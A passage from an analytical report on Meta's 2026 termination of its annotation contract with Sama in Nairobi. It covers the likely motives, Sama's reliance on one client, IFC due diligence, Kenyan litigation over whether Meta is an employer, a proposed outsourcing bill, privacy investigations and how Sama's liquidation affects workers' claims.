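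Sama could still have been at fault itself, for example by letting staff bring in phones, ignoring complaints about intimate clips or giving people access to footage they didn't need to see. Any of these would be a good reason to drop a contractor, but Meta hasn't publicly accused Sama of any of them.

Retaliation is harder to assess, partly because the word can mean several things. Sama's staff had promised confidentiality, and some of them talked. If confidentiality was the standard Meta had in mind, Meta and Wambalo are describing the same event but disagree about whether it was wrong. A client may have a contractual right to leave a supplier whose staff disclose its business, even when the public had good reason to want the disclosure.

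Ending the contract would have been a clumsy way to silence the Nairobi workers, because it took away the jobs that had kept many of them quiet. Grace gave her interview after losing hers. The decision would have worked better as a warning to annotators at other firms. Many of them will have taken it as one, which is a harm even if Meta didn't intend it.

Equidem suggests that Meta had another motive, to get away from Kenyan litigation. It notes that the redundancies came as lawsuits by former moderators were moving towards trial. But the moderators had been suing since 2022, and Meta kept sending Sama annotation work throughout. The lawsuits may have made Sama less attractive as a partner, but they don't explain why the queue was empty on 27 February.

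The newspapers' investigation almost certainly triggered the end of the contract. Meta most likely ended it because Sama had become an embarrassment and Meta wanted some distance from it. The decision would then be partly a response to a data-handling failure and partly a punishment of the people who talked, though not a considered or deliberate case of either.

Meta's termination notice would be the best evidence of why it ended the contract. Outsourcing contracts commonly let a client leave for convenience, which requires notice but no reason, or for breach, which requires the client to identify the breach and often to give the supplier time to fix it. Sama insists that it never heard of any failure, which suggests that Meta left for convenience or let the contract expire. If the notice names a security lapse from before 27 February, Meta's explanation becomes much stronger. If it cites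 the confidentiality clause, that would largely prove Wambalo right.

If the notice gives no reasons, the next document to request would be Meta's record of what it found when it looked into the workers' claims in March. If Meta had been planning to move the work before the investigation came out, its internal messages from January and February should show that.

### Dependence on one client

An outsourcing firm hires to match its clients' orders. When a client stops sending work, the firm loses that income almost immediately but still has to pay its workers. At Sama's minimum salary, employing 1,108 people costs at least 34 million shillings a month, or about $260,000, before rent, insurance and supervisors' higher pay. Few companies could keep everyone on for long while they looked for another client.

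A firm with many clients of similar size can move people between projects. Sama did this when it gave up its work for OpenAI in 2022. Vota recounts that most of the roughly three dozen people affected moved to lower-paid projects and the others lost their jobs. Moving a thousand people would have needed another client almost as large as Meta. Sama told the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, that it had more than 4,500 workers in Africa in 2022. The April redundancies equalled about a quarter of that number.

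Sama probably became more dependent on Meta when it left content moderation in 2023. Tech-ish describes Sama as a data annotation company, and annotation for Meta was a large part of its remaining work in Nairobi. The annotators had skills general enough to use on other customers' data, but Sama couldn't simply use Meta's software for that work.

Dependence on one client also affected how Sama treated its staff long before April. Vota notes that Sama's letter dismissing Daniel Motaung, the moderator who had tried to form a union, accused him of putting the relationship with Facebook at great risk. Whatever the merits of that case, a manager who knows that one client pays for a thousand jobs has an obvious reason to discourage anyone from upsetting it, and might even believe that this protects the other workers. The fear of losing the client was not irrational, since it did leave in 2026 after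 some workers talked.

The Oversight Lab complained mainly about Kenya's dependence on outsourcing. In the statement that HapaKenya reported, it compared building the country's part in the AI industry on outsourcing firms to "building a house on sand", and accused the government of shielding them. It also objected to a bill that it said would give technology companies immunity for violating people's rights. Mercy Mutemi, who leads the group, told the BBC that outsourcing was a "very flimsy foundation" for an industry. In a radio interview a week after the redundancy notice, she asked why anybody would dismiss a thousand data labellers when the world wanted more of them (Owuor, 2026, *Mutemi*). She answered that companies use workers for a short time, fire them, and do the same with the next kind of work.

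The group put the number of Kenyans affected so far at nearly 2,000. The 1,108 redundancies and the more than 250 moderators dismissed in 2023 account for about 1,360 of them, and HapaKenya's report doesn't explain the rest. The group's statement that outsourcing "cannot lead to economic growth" also went too far, given the earnings gains in the randomised trial. Vota adds that participants who had left jobs at the delivery centre still reported higher earnings at the end of the study. That comparison is weaker because people who leave a job aren't a random sample, but it suggests that some of the benefit lasted.

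The group's argument about stability is stronger. A thousand jobs that depend on a decision by one company in California are worth less than a thousand jobs spread over twenty clients, even at the same pay.

### What the International Finance Corporation examined

Vota argues that Sama's funders never accounted for this risk, and his main example is the IFC. The IFC's *Summary of Investment Information* (2022) describes a proposed investment of up to $10 million in Sama, mostly to fund the company's expansion in Uganda.

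Before deciding, the IFC looked at working conditions. According to its *Environmental & Social Review Summary* (2022), staff visited sites in Kampala, Gulu and Nairobi over three days in September 2022. They met Sama's chief executive, human resources manager and other managers, and interviewed safety committee representatives from Kenya and Uganda. They also reviewed the company's policies, procedures, monitoring records and audit reports. All the ordinary employees they interviewed were in Uganda.

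The summary's description of the review doesn't mention client contracts, Meta's share of Sama's income or what would happen to staff if a large client left. Reviewers could have asked to see the termination clause in the Meta contract and compared it with the month's notice that Kenyan law gives workers. That comparison would have shown, four years before the layoffs, whether Meta could leave faster than Sama could lawfully lay people off.

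Vota's conclusion still goes a little beyond the evidence. Investors normally examine a company's dependence on one customer in their financial checks, not in an environmental and social review. The IFC doesn't publish its financial checks, so its analysts may have noticed the risk and accepted it. The money was also meant mainly for Uganda, which may have made the Nairobi contract look less important than it was.

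IFC's labour standard does cover large-scale job cuts, which *Guidance Note 2* (2012) calls retrenchment. In a letter to campaigners about its clients in general, IFC described retrenchment as a last resort and said companies must follow the standard, which requires them to analyse the alternatives first. Such an analysis can help when a company has several ways to save money, but it could have done much less for the annotators in April, after their employer had lost the work and failed to get it back.

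An investor would have had to set a rule about client contracts earlier. It could have required Sama to negotiate three months' notice from any client that accounted for more than, say, a fifth of its jobs, or to make such clients pay into a severance fund. Either requirement would have raised Sama's prices and might have lost it some business. But with three months' notice from Meta, Sama could have kept people on the payroll for the full month required by law and had two more months to look for other work for them.

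## Who is legally answerable to the workers

Sama was the annotators' formal employer. It hired them, signed their contracts and paid their wages, so a worker seeking severance or damages would normally sue Sama. But Meta supplied the software and the work queues, and its tracking system recorded the annotators' breaks and output. By November 2026 Sama was liquidating, so it matters to many workers whether Meta owes them anything too. No Kenyan court has made a final ruling on that question.

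### Whether Meta shares an employer's duties

Kenya's Employment Act defines an employer as a person or company that has entered into a contract of service to employ somebody, and includes that employer's agents, foremen and managers. In June 2023, Judge Byram Ongaya of the Employment and Labour Relations Court applied this definition to Meta in a case about Facebook moderators. Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* reports that he found Meta "owned the job" and was the moderators' principal employer, while Sama was merely its agent and manager. Nothias (2026), a researcher at New York University, adds that the judge relied partly on the moderators' use of Facebook's own software.

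This reasoning is incomplete because the definition of an employer starts with whoever made the contract of service, and the moderators' contracts named Sama. To hold Meta answerable as an employer, a judge has to find either that Sama signed on Meta's behalf or that Meta had an unwritten contract with the workers.

English judges have sometimes found an unwritten contract of this kind. In *Cable & Wireless v Muscat* (2006), the Court of Appeal in London held that a man who worked for a telecoms company through an agency was the company's employee, although his written agreement was with the agency. The test is whether such a contract is necessary to explain how the parties behaved, and English courts have since applied it strictly. Ongaya cited the case. The lawyer for Majorel, the outsourcing firm that replaced Sama as Facebook's moderator, replied that there was no need to infer a second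 employer because Sama already accepted that it was the employer. Kenya's Court of Appeal records this argument in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024).

Meta's lawyer made much the same argument. She said that the contracts were explicit, that Meta had no part in recruiting the moderators, and that it could neither change the contracts' terms nor stop Sama from ending them. Sama has helped Meta's case by consistently taking responsibility as the employer, despite facing a large claim.

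From what is known about the glasses project, Meta seems to have controlled most of the work itself, including the clips, the tools and the measurement of output. Sama controlled pay, shifts, leave and contract renewals. Sama's control over employment terms makes it hard to argue that it was only a front for Meta, but a court could reasonably hold each company responsible for what it controlled.

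Meta could also have legal duties to the workers without being their employer. A company that sends people material it knows may harm them might owe them a duty of care under negligence law. Kenya's constitution gives everyone a right to fair labour practices, and its Bill of Rights binds private companies as well as the state. Meta argues that the constitution doesn't apply to it as a foreign company.

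The choice between these arguments affects what a worker could recover. Meta, unlike Sama, could have removed the clip of the woman undressing by the bed from the queue, so an annotator whom such clips made ill would have a fairly good negligence argument against Meta. An annotator who wants unpaid severance has a much harder case against Meta, because a customer doesn't usually owe severance to a supplier's staff. Meta's liability is therefore easiest to argue for psychological harm, but most of the 1,108 workers probably have claims about notice, severance and the loss of their jobs.

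Workers in Spain are also trying to hold Meta legally responsible. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a minority union has sued Meta and its contractor Telus in Barcelona over 2,062 redundancies that followed the end of a moderation contract. More than half of those workers had started legal action over pay discrimination, and the union calls the layoffs retaliation. The larger unions had already agreed a redundancy package with Telus, so the Spanish workers have a settlement even if the lawsuit fails.

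### The Facebook moderators' cases

Daniel Motaung, the moderator whom Sama dismissed in 2019 after he organised a strike, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health support. Meta asked the court to drop it from the case because it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland.

In February 2023 Judge Jacob Gakeri refused to throw out Motaung's claim against the foreign companies. Nothias attributes this partly to the argument that Meta offers its products and earns advertising revenue in Kenya. Gakeri gave a narrower reason in the passage that Kenya's Court of Appeal quoted in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). He found a problem with how Motaung had served legal papers on the companies, and decided that it was fairer to let him correct it than to dismiss the claim. In January 2024,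 about twenty months after he sued, Motaung got permission to serve them abroad.

By then, Sama's moderators had brought a second case. On 9 January 2023 Sama invited them to a meeting about redundancy, and on 31 March it stopped doing content moderation. Meanwhile, Majorel was recruiting people to do the same work. Forty-three moderators sued in March, and another 133 joined them in April. They called the redundancy a sham and a punishment for Motaung's lawsuit, and alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them.

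Ongaya's ruling of 2 June 2023 gave the moderators nearly all the short-term relief they had asked for. He barred Meta and Sama from ending the moderators' contracts before the trial and extended any that would have run out. He also barred Meta from moving the work to Majorel unless the moderators kept their jobs on the same terms or better. He ordered Meta and Sama to provide proper medical and psychiatric care "in place of 'wellness counselling'".

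The moderators said they went unpaid during the months when the orders were supposed to protect them, and asked the court to hold Meta and its contractors in contempt. Judge Mathews Nduma Nderi declined in December 2023. According to DW's *Kenya*, he accepted that the companies had done things "which they thought were lawful". Meta had agreed to mediation that August, but the talks failed. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused the companies of asking for extensions to buy time.

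On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal issued two judgments. In one, it rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no power over it, so both cases could go to trial. In the other, it ruled against the moderators and set aside Ongaya's orders. The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that it did so because he had made final orders at a preliminary stage.

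The appeal judges set the orders aside in the second judgment, so the finding that Meta was the "true employer" no longer stands. They reportedly objected to the timing of the finding, and whether Meta was an employer remains a question for the trial. Nothias describes the finding without mentioning that the judges set the orders aside, which gives the impression that it still stands.

When Sama challenged Ongaya's orders, its lawyer said the moderators had produced only one medical report, about a case of insomnia. A psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, later examined 140 of them. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reports his opinion that many still showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder and major depression about a year after they had stopped moderating. According to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, at least 40 of the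 moderators in the case were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication to cope.

These diagnoses are much better evidence of harm than interviews, though the patients were suing for damages, and some may have had other causes of distress, such as losing their income or facing deportation. Given the number of severe cases and the nature of the material, moderation still very likely caused much of the illness.

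Progress since 2024 has been slow. Meta said it would go to the Supreme Court and asked Nderi to pause the redundancy case. Nation's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reports that he refused because his court had no power to second-guess the Court of Appeal. It isn't clear what became of the Supreme Court appeal. Nderi was due to give rulings on 12 February 2026 but postponed them, according to Capital FM (2026).

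The moderators then won a ruling, which Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported on 22 April. The court, which had combined the two cases, ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to be cross-examined on a sworn statement that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its system had no surveillance features. It also ordered people who had given statements for Sama to testify. In November the moderators were still seeking compensation, and no court appears to have ruled on whether Meta and Sama broke the law.

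Reports of how much the 185 moderators are seeking are unreliable. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives $1.6 billion, but Nothias gives 1.6 billion as the size of a fund sought in a different lawsuit, about hate speech in Ethiopia. A lawyer in the Court of Appeal cited one million shillings per moderator, while Nation mentions ten million. Even at ten million each, the total would be about $14 million, less than a hundredth of $1.6 billion.

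### What annotators could take from these cases

For the annotators, the most useful part of the Facebook moderators' litigation is the ruling that Meta can be sued in Kenya. The annotators worked in the same city and for the same two companies as the moderators, so Meta would struggle to argue that a Kenyan employment court can hear a dispute about Facebook posts but not one about glasses footage.

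In the Ethiopian lawsuit, Kenya's High Court also found that it had jurisdiction over Meta, but on a different basis. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the judge relied on the content review centre in Nairobi, which was operating when the claimants filed their petition in December 2022 and stopped three months later. Annotators who sue after April 2026 would be doing so after their work had ended, so Meta could argue that this reasoning doesn't cover them. The employment court has given less weight to dates and has looked instead to where the alleged violations happened, which for the annotators was plainly Nairobi.

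O'Hanlon's cross-examination could also help the annotators. If O'Hanlon concedes that Meta monitored moderators closely, it will be harder for Meta to deny that it monitored annotators as Grace, the former annotator, described. If O'Hanlon's statement holds up, annotators would need evidence about their own software, which may have worked differently. An earlier sworn statement by Annepeace Alwala, Sama's country lead, dealt with who tracked the moderators' work, but the published judgment mixes up the companies' labels at that point, so it's hard to be sure which company she meant.

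The moderators' claim that their redundancy was a sham is weaker when applied to the glasses annotators. In 2023 Majorel was hiring in Nairobi for the jobs that Sama was abolishing, so the moderators could point to work that still existed there. Nobody has shown that Meta moved the glasses work to another Kenyan firm.

The annotators may have the stronger complaint about procedure. Sama said it held several consultation meetings between January and the end of February 2023, and about eleven weeks passed between the first meeting and its exit from moderation. In 2026, although Sama already had experience running a longer process, many of the annotators' jobs reportedly ended about two weeks after the notice.

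The psychiatric evidence applies least to the annotators, because the moderators Kanyanya examined had watched much more violent material. Annotators would need their own diagnoses and Meta's records of what they had watched. The need for those records is another practical reason to keep Meta in any lawsuit.

### The annotators' own lawsuit

On 3 August 2026 Muthoni reported that 30 former workers had sued Meta and Sama. The headline refers to them as moderators, but their lawsuit also covers the glasses. One worker, MAE, accuses the companies of dismissing people who don't comply. He describes his job as labelling, transcribing and checking images and audio, so his accusation is more relevant to the annotators than the headline implies.

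MAE describes worse conditions than the February investigation did. He says that his first tasks were all sexual, that some of the material showed children aged 13 to 18, and that he and his colleagues had no support. He says they saw bombing, gunfights and strangling when the glasses project arrived. He may have worked on a different queue from the Swedish newspapers' witnesses, or he may be confusing several projects, as he had done Meta work since 2017. If he is right about the violence, the glasses footage was more dangerous to annotators than the earlier testimony suggested.

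He also says that he tried to protest about the work and that Sama responded by giving him a confidentiality agreement to sign, a rare specific example of an annotator objecting. This is a bad way to treat a complaint, but it isn't dismissal. Sama ended his job on 30 April, along with many others, and he claims it did so to frustrate the workers' grievances. If he received notice with the others on 16 April, the two dates would also confirm that Sama cut the notice period short.

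A second claimant, DHM, says that workers who protested were invited to a meeting and told their jobs would end. A judge would probably want more proof of consultation than an announcement. Documents DHM filed show that in January 2026 daily working time rose from seven hours to eight hours and 26 minutes and the break fell from 46 minutes to 30. He is also quoted as saying that shifts grew from eight hours to nine "in June this year". The Meta work had ended by then, so either the date is wrong or he stayed on in another job.

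Unlike the newspapers' witnesses, the claimants have produced documents. One is a message of 5 March in which a Sama official told staff not to comment to journalists and to notify their manager of any approach. The instruction is fairly ordinary. It supports Grace's account that Sama was worried about leaks, but it contains no threat, so it doesn't confirm the one she described. The claimants also attached links to about a dozen pieces of lewd content. If any came from the glasses, a judge may be able to see material that the reporters never saw.

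The workers want the court to void their confidentiality agreements and to award each of them 100 million shillings, about $770,000. Muthoni gives the total as 3.6 billion shillings, which would fit 36 claimants rather than 30. Each claim is far larger than what a Kenyan court normally awards for unfair dismissal, where the limit is a year's pay. To receive close to that amount, the workers would have to win on constitutional rights or psychological harm. The denials at the end of Muthoni's article concern the older moderators' case, and it isn't clear how Meta and Sama have responded to this one.

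The 30 are a small fraction of the people who lost their jobs. Nabiswa says in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for exploitative conditions. This group may include people from earlier projects.

### The outsourcing bill

A bill introduced in 2024 by Aaron Cheruiyot, the majority leader in Kenya's Senate, could make such lawsuits much harder. Under the outsourcing provisions of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, workers with an employment claim could sue the outsourcing firm that hired them but not the firm's client. That December, President William Ruto presented the change as protection for companies that had faced trouble in the courts.

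The government has a serious reason for wanting it. Kenya competes with countries such as India and the Philippines for outsourcing work, and a foreign client may go elsewhere if hiring a Nairobi contractor exposes it to years of litigation. The moderators' cases show that the risk is real. Gathimba argues that the government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has effectively taken Meta's side.

But the bill would leave workers dependent on a company that may have just lost the income it needs to pay their severance. If the client is immune, nobody else has to make up the shortfall. The bill would also weaken the client's incentive to keep harmful clips out of the queue, which the contractor often can't do.

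Lawmakers could choose something in between, such as making clients liable for unpaid wages and severance up to a fixed sum, and for harm from material they selected. Clients could price a capped liability into a contract more easily than the risk of an open-ended lawsuit. California, where Meta is based, already makes some businesses share responsibility for the wages of workers supplied by a labour contractor, but only for work done on the client's premises.

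The Oversight Lab was still fighting the bill in April 2026. Tech workers have also challenged it, but it isn't clear how far the challenge or the bill has progressed since. If the bill becomes law, the workers could argue in court that it violates their constitutional rights to fair labour practices and access to justice. Kenyan courts generally presume that a new statute doesn't apply to past events, so the existing claims against Meta should survive unless Parliament clearly provides otherwise.

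### The privacy inquiries and the consumer lawsuit

The official investigations concern the people who were filmed, not the annotators. HapaKenya (2026) reports that Kenya's privacy regulator, the ODPC, confirmed on 31 March 2026 that it had opened an investigation of the glasses on its own initiative. More than 150 organisations signed a letter supporting the investigation, but it isn't clear how far it has got. Kenya's Data Protection Act caps the regulator's fines at five million shillings (about $38,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, and any fine would go to the state. The woman in the bedside clip might be entitled to compensation for misuse of her data, but the annotator who labelled the clip would not be entitled to compensation for having had to watch it.

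Annotators have data rights too. The ODPC could examine whether Sama's biometric scans and Meta's log of breaks collected more data than the companies needed, but the published descriptions of its investigation concern the footage.

The letter that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office sent to Meta requested information and made no finding of wrongdoing. There is no clear public account of what followed. In the United States, Meta was still contesting the buyers' lawsuit over its privacy advertising in September 2026. Part of its defence is that users agreed to review, but a wearer's consent doesn't determine what an employer owes its annotators.

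Workers could still benefit indirectly. A regulator or an American court can make Meta hand over records that an annotator cannot practically get, such as how often the filter failed or what Meta's contract required of Sama. A finding that Meta should never have sent certain clips to Nairobi would also help an annotator who had refused to label one. But a settlement could keep the records confidential, and Meta could satisfy everyone in these proceedings by improving its filter and privacy notice without paying any workers.

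### Sama's liquidation

On 9 November 2026 Perrigo reported in TIME that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. His source was a letter to creditors in which the company blamed lawsuits.

Lawsuits are probably only part of the explanation. The moderators had been suing for more than four years, apparently without a final award of damages, so the lawsuits must so far have hurt Sama mainly through legal fees, lost management time and lost customers. These losses can ruin a company, particularly one that sells itself on ethical employment. But Sama had also lost Meta's business seven months earlier, and might well have survived the lawsuits if it had kept that business.

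For workers, much depends on which Sama is liquidating. Their employer was Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, a separate company from the American business in San Francisco. If only the American company is closing, the Kenyan one still owes its staff whatever it owed before, though it may have little money without its parent. The staff would not automatically have a claim on the parent's assets. If the Kenyan company is in liquidation too, Kenya's Insolvency Act of 2015 decides who gets paid first, in roughly this order:

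1. A lender with security over a particular asset, such as a building, takes what that asset sells for.
2. The liquidator takes fees and expenses.
3. Employees receive unpaid wages from the last four months before the liquidation, holiday pay and redundancy compensation, up to 200,000 shillings each.
4. The state collects certain taxes.
5. Lenders with a general charge over assets that change from day to day, such as stock and money owed by customers, are paid from those assets, with a portion held back for unsecured creditors.
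6. Ordinary creditors share what is left in proportion to their claims. They include landlords and suppliers, and employees for anything above their limit.

This is fairly generous to somebody with a modest redundancy claim. Grace's minimum severance of about 150,000 shillings would fit under the limit, so she would rank ahead of the tax authorities and most lenders. She would still get nothing if secured lenders and the liquidator's fees used up the money. Kenyan law also lets employees of an insolvent company apply to the National Social Security Fund for part of their unpaid wages and some other debts owed to them, but the amounts are small.

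People claiming damages are much worse off than those owed wages or severance, because compensation for psychological harm would normally rank with the claims of ordinary creditors. Suppose a court awards a former annotator one million shillings for an illness that the work caused, and Sama can pay ordinary creditors only 10% of what it owes them. She would receive 100,000 shillings. If the court had also held Meta jointly liable for the whole award, because it had employed or harmed her, she could collect the other 900,000 from Meta.

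Liquidation may also slow the lawsuits. Once a Kenyan court orders a company into liquidation, claimants need the court's permission to continue suing it. They can continue suing Meta, but they will need evidence from Sama, which is closing its offices and letting its managers go. The April order for Sama's witnesses to testify will be harder to carry out if those witnesses have left. Workers' lawyers would be wise to ask the liquidator early to preserve shift records, complaints and the Meta contract.

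Workers who win a judgment against Meta may have to enforce it in California if the company has few assets in Kenya, where it has told the courts it has no operations. California courts generally recognise foreign judgments for money, other than fines and penalties, but Meta could argue again that the Kenyan court lacked jurisdiction over it. The workers could reasonably reply that Meta has already argued this in Nairobi and lost. Enforcement would still mean more litigation, and the moderators who sued first have been waiting since 2022.
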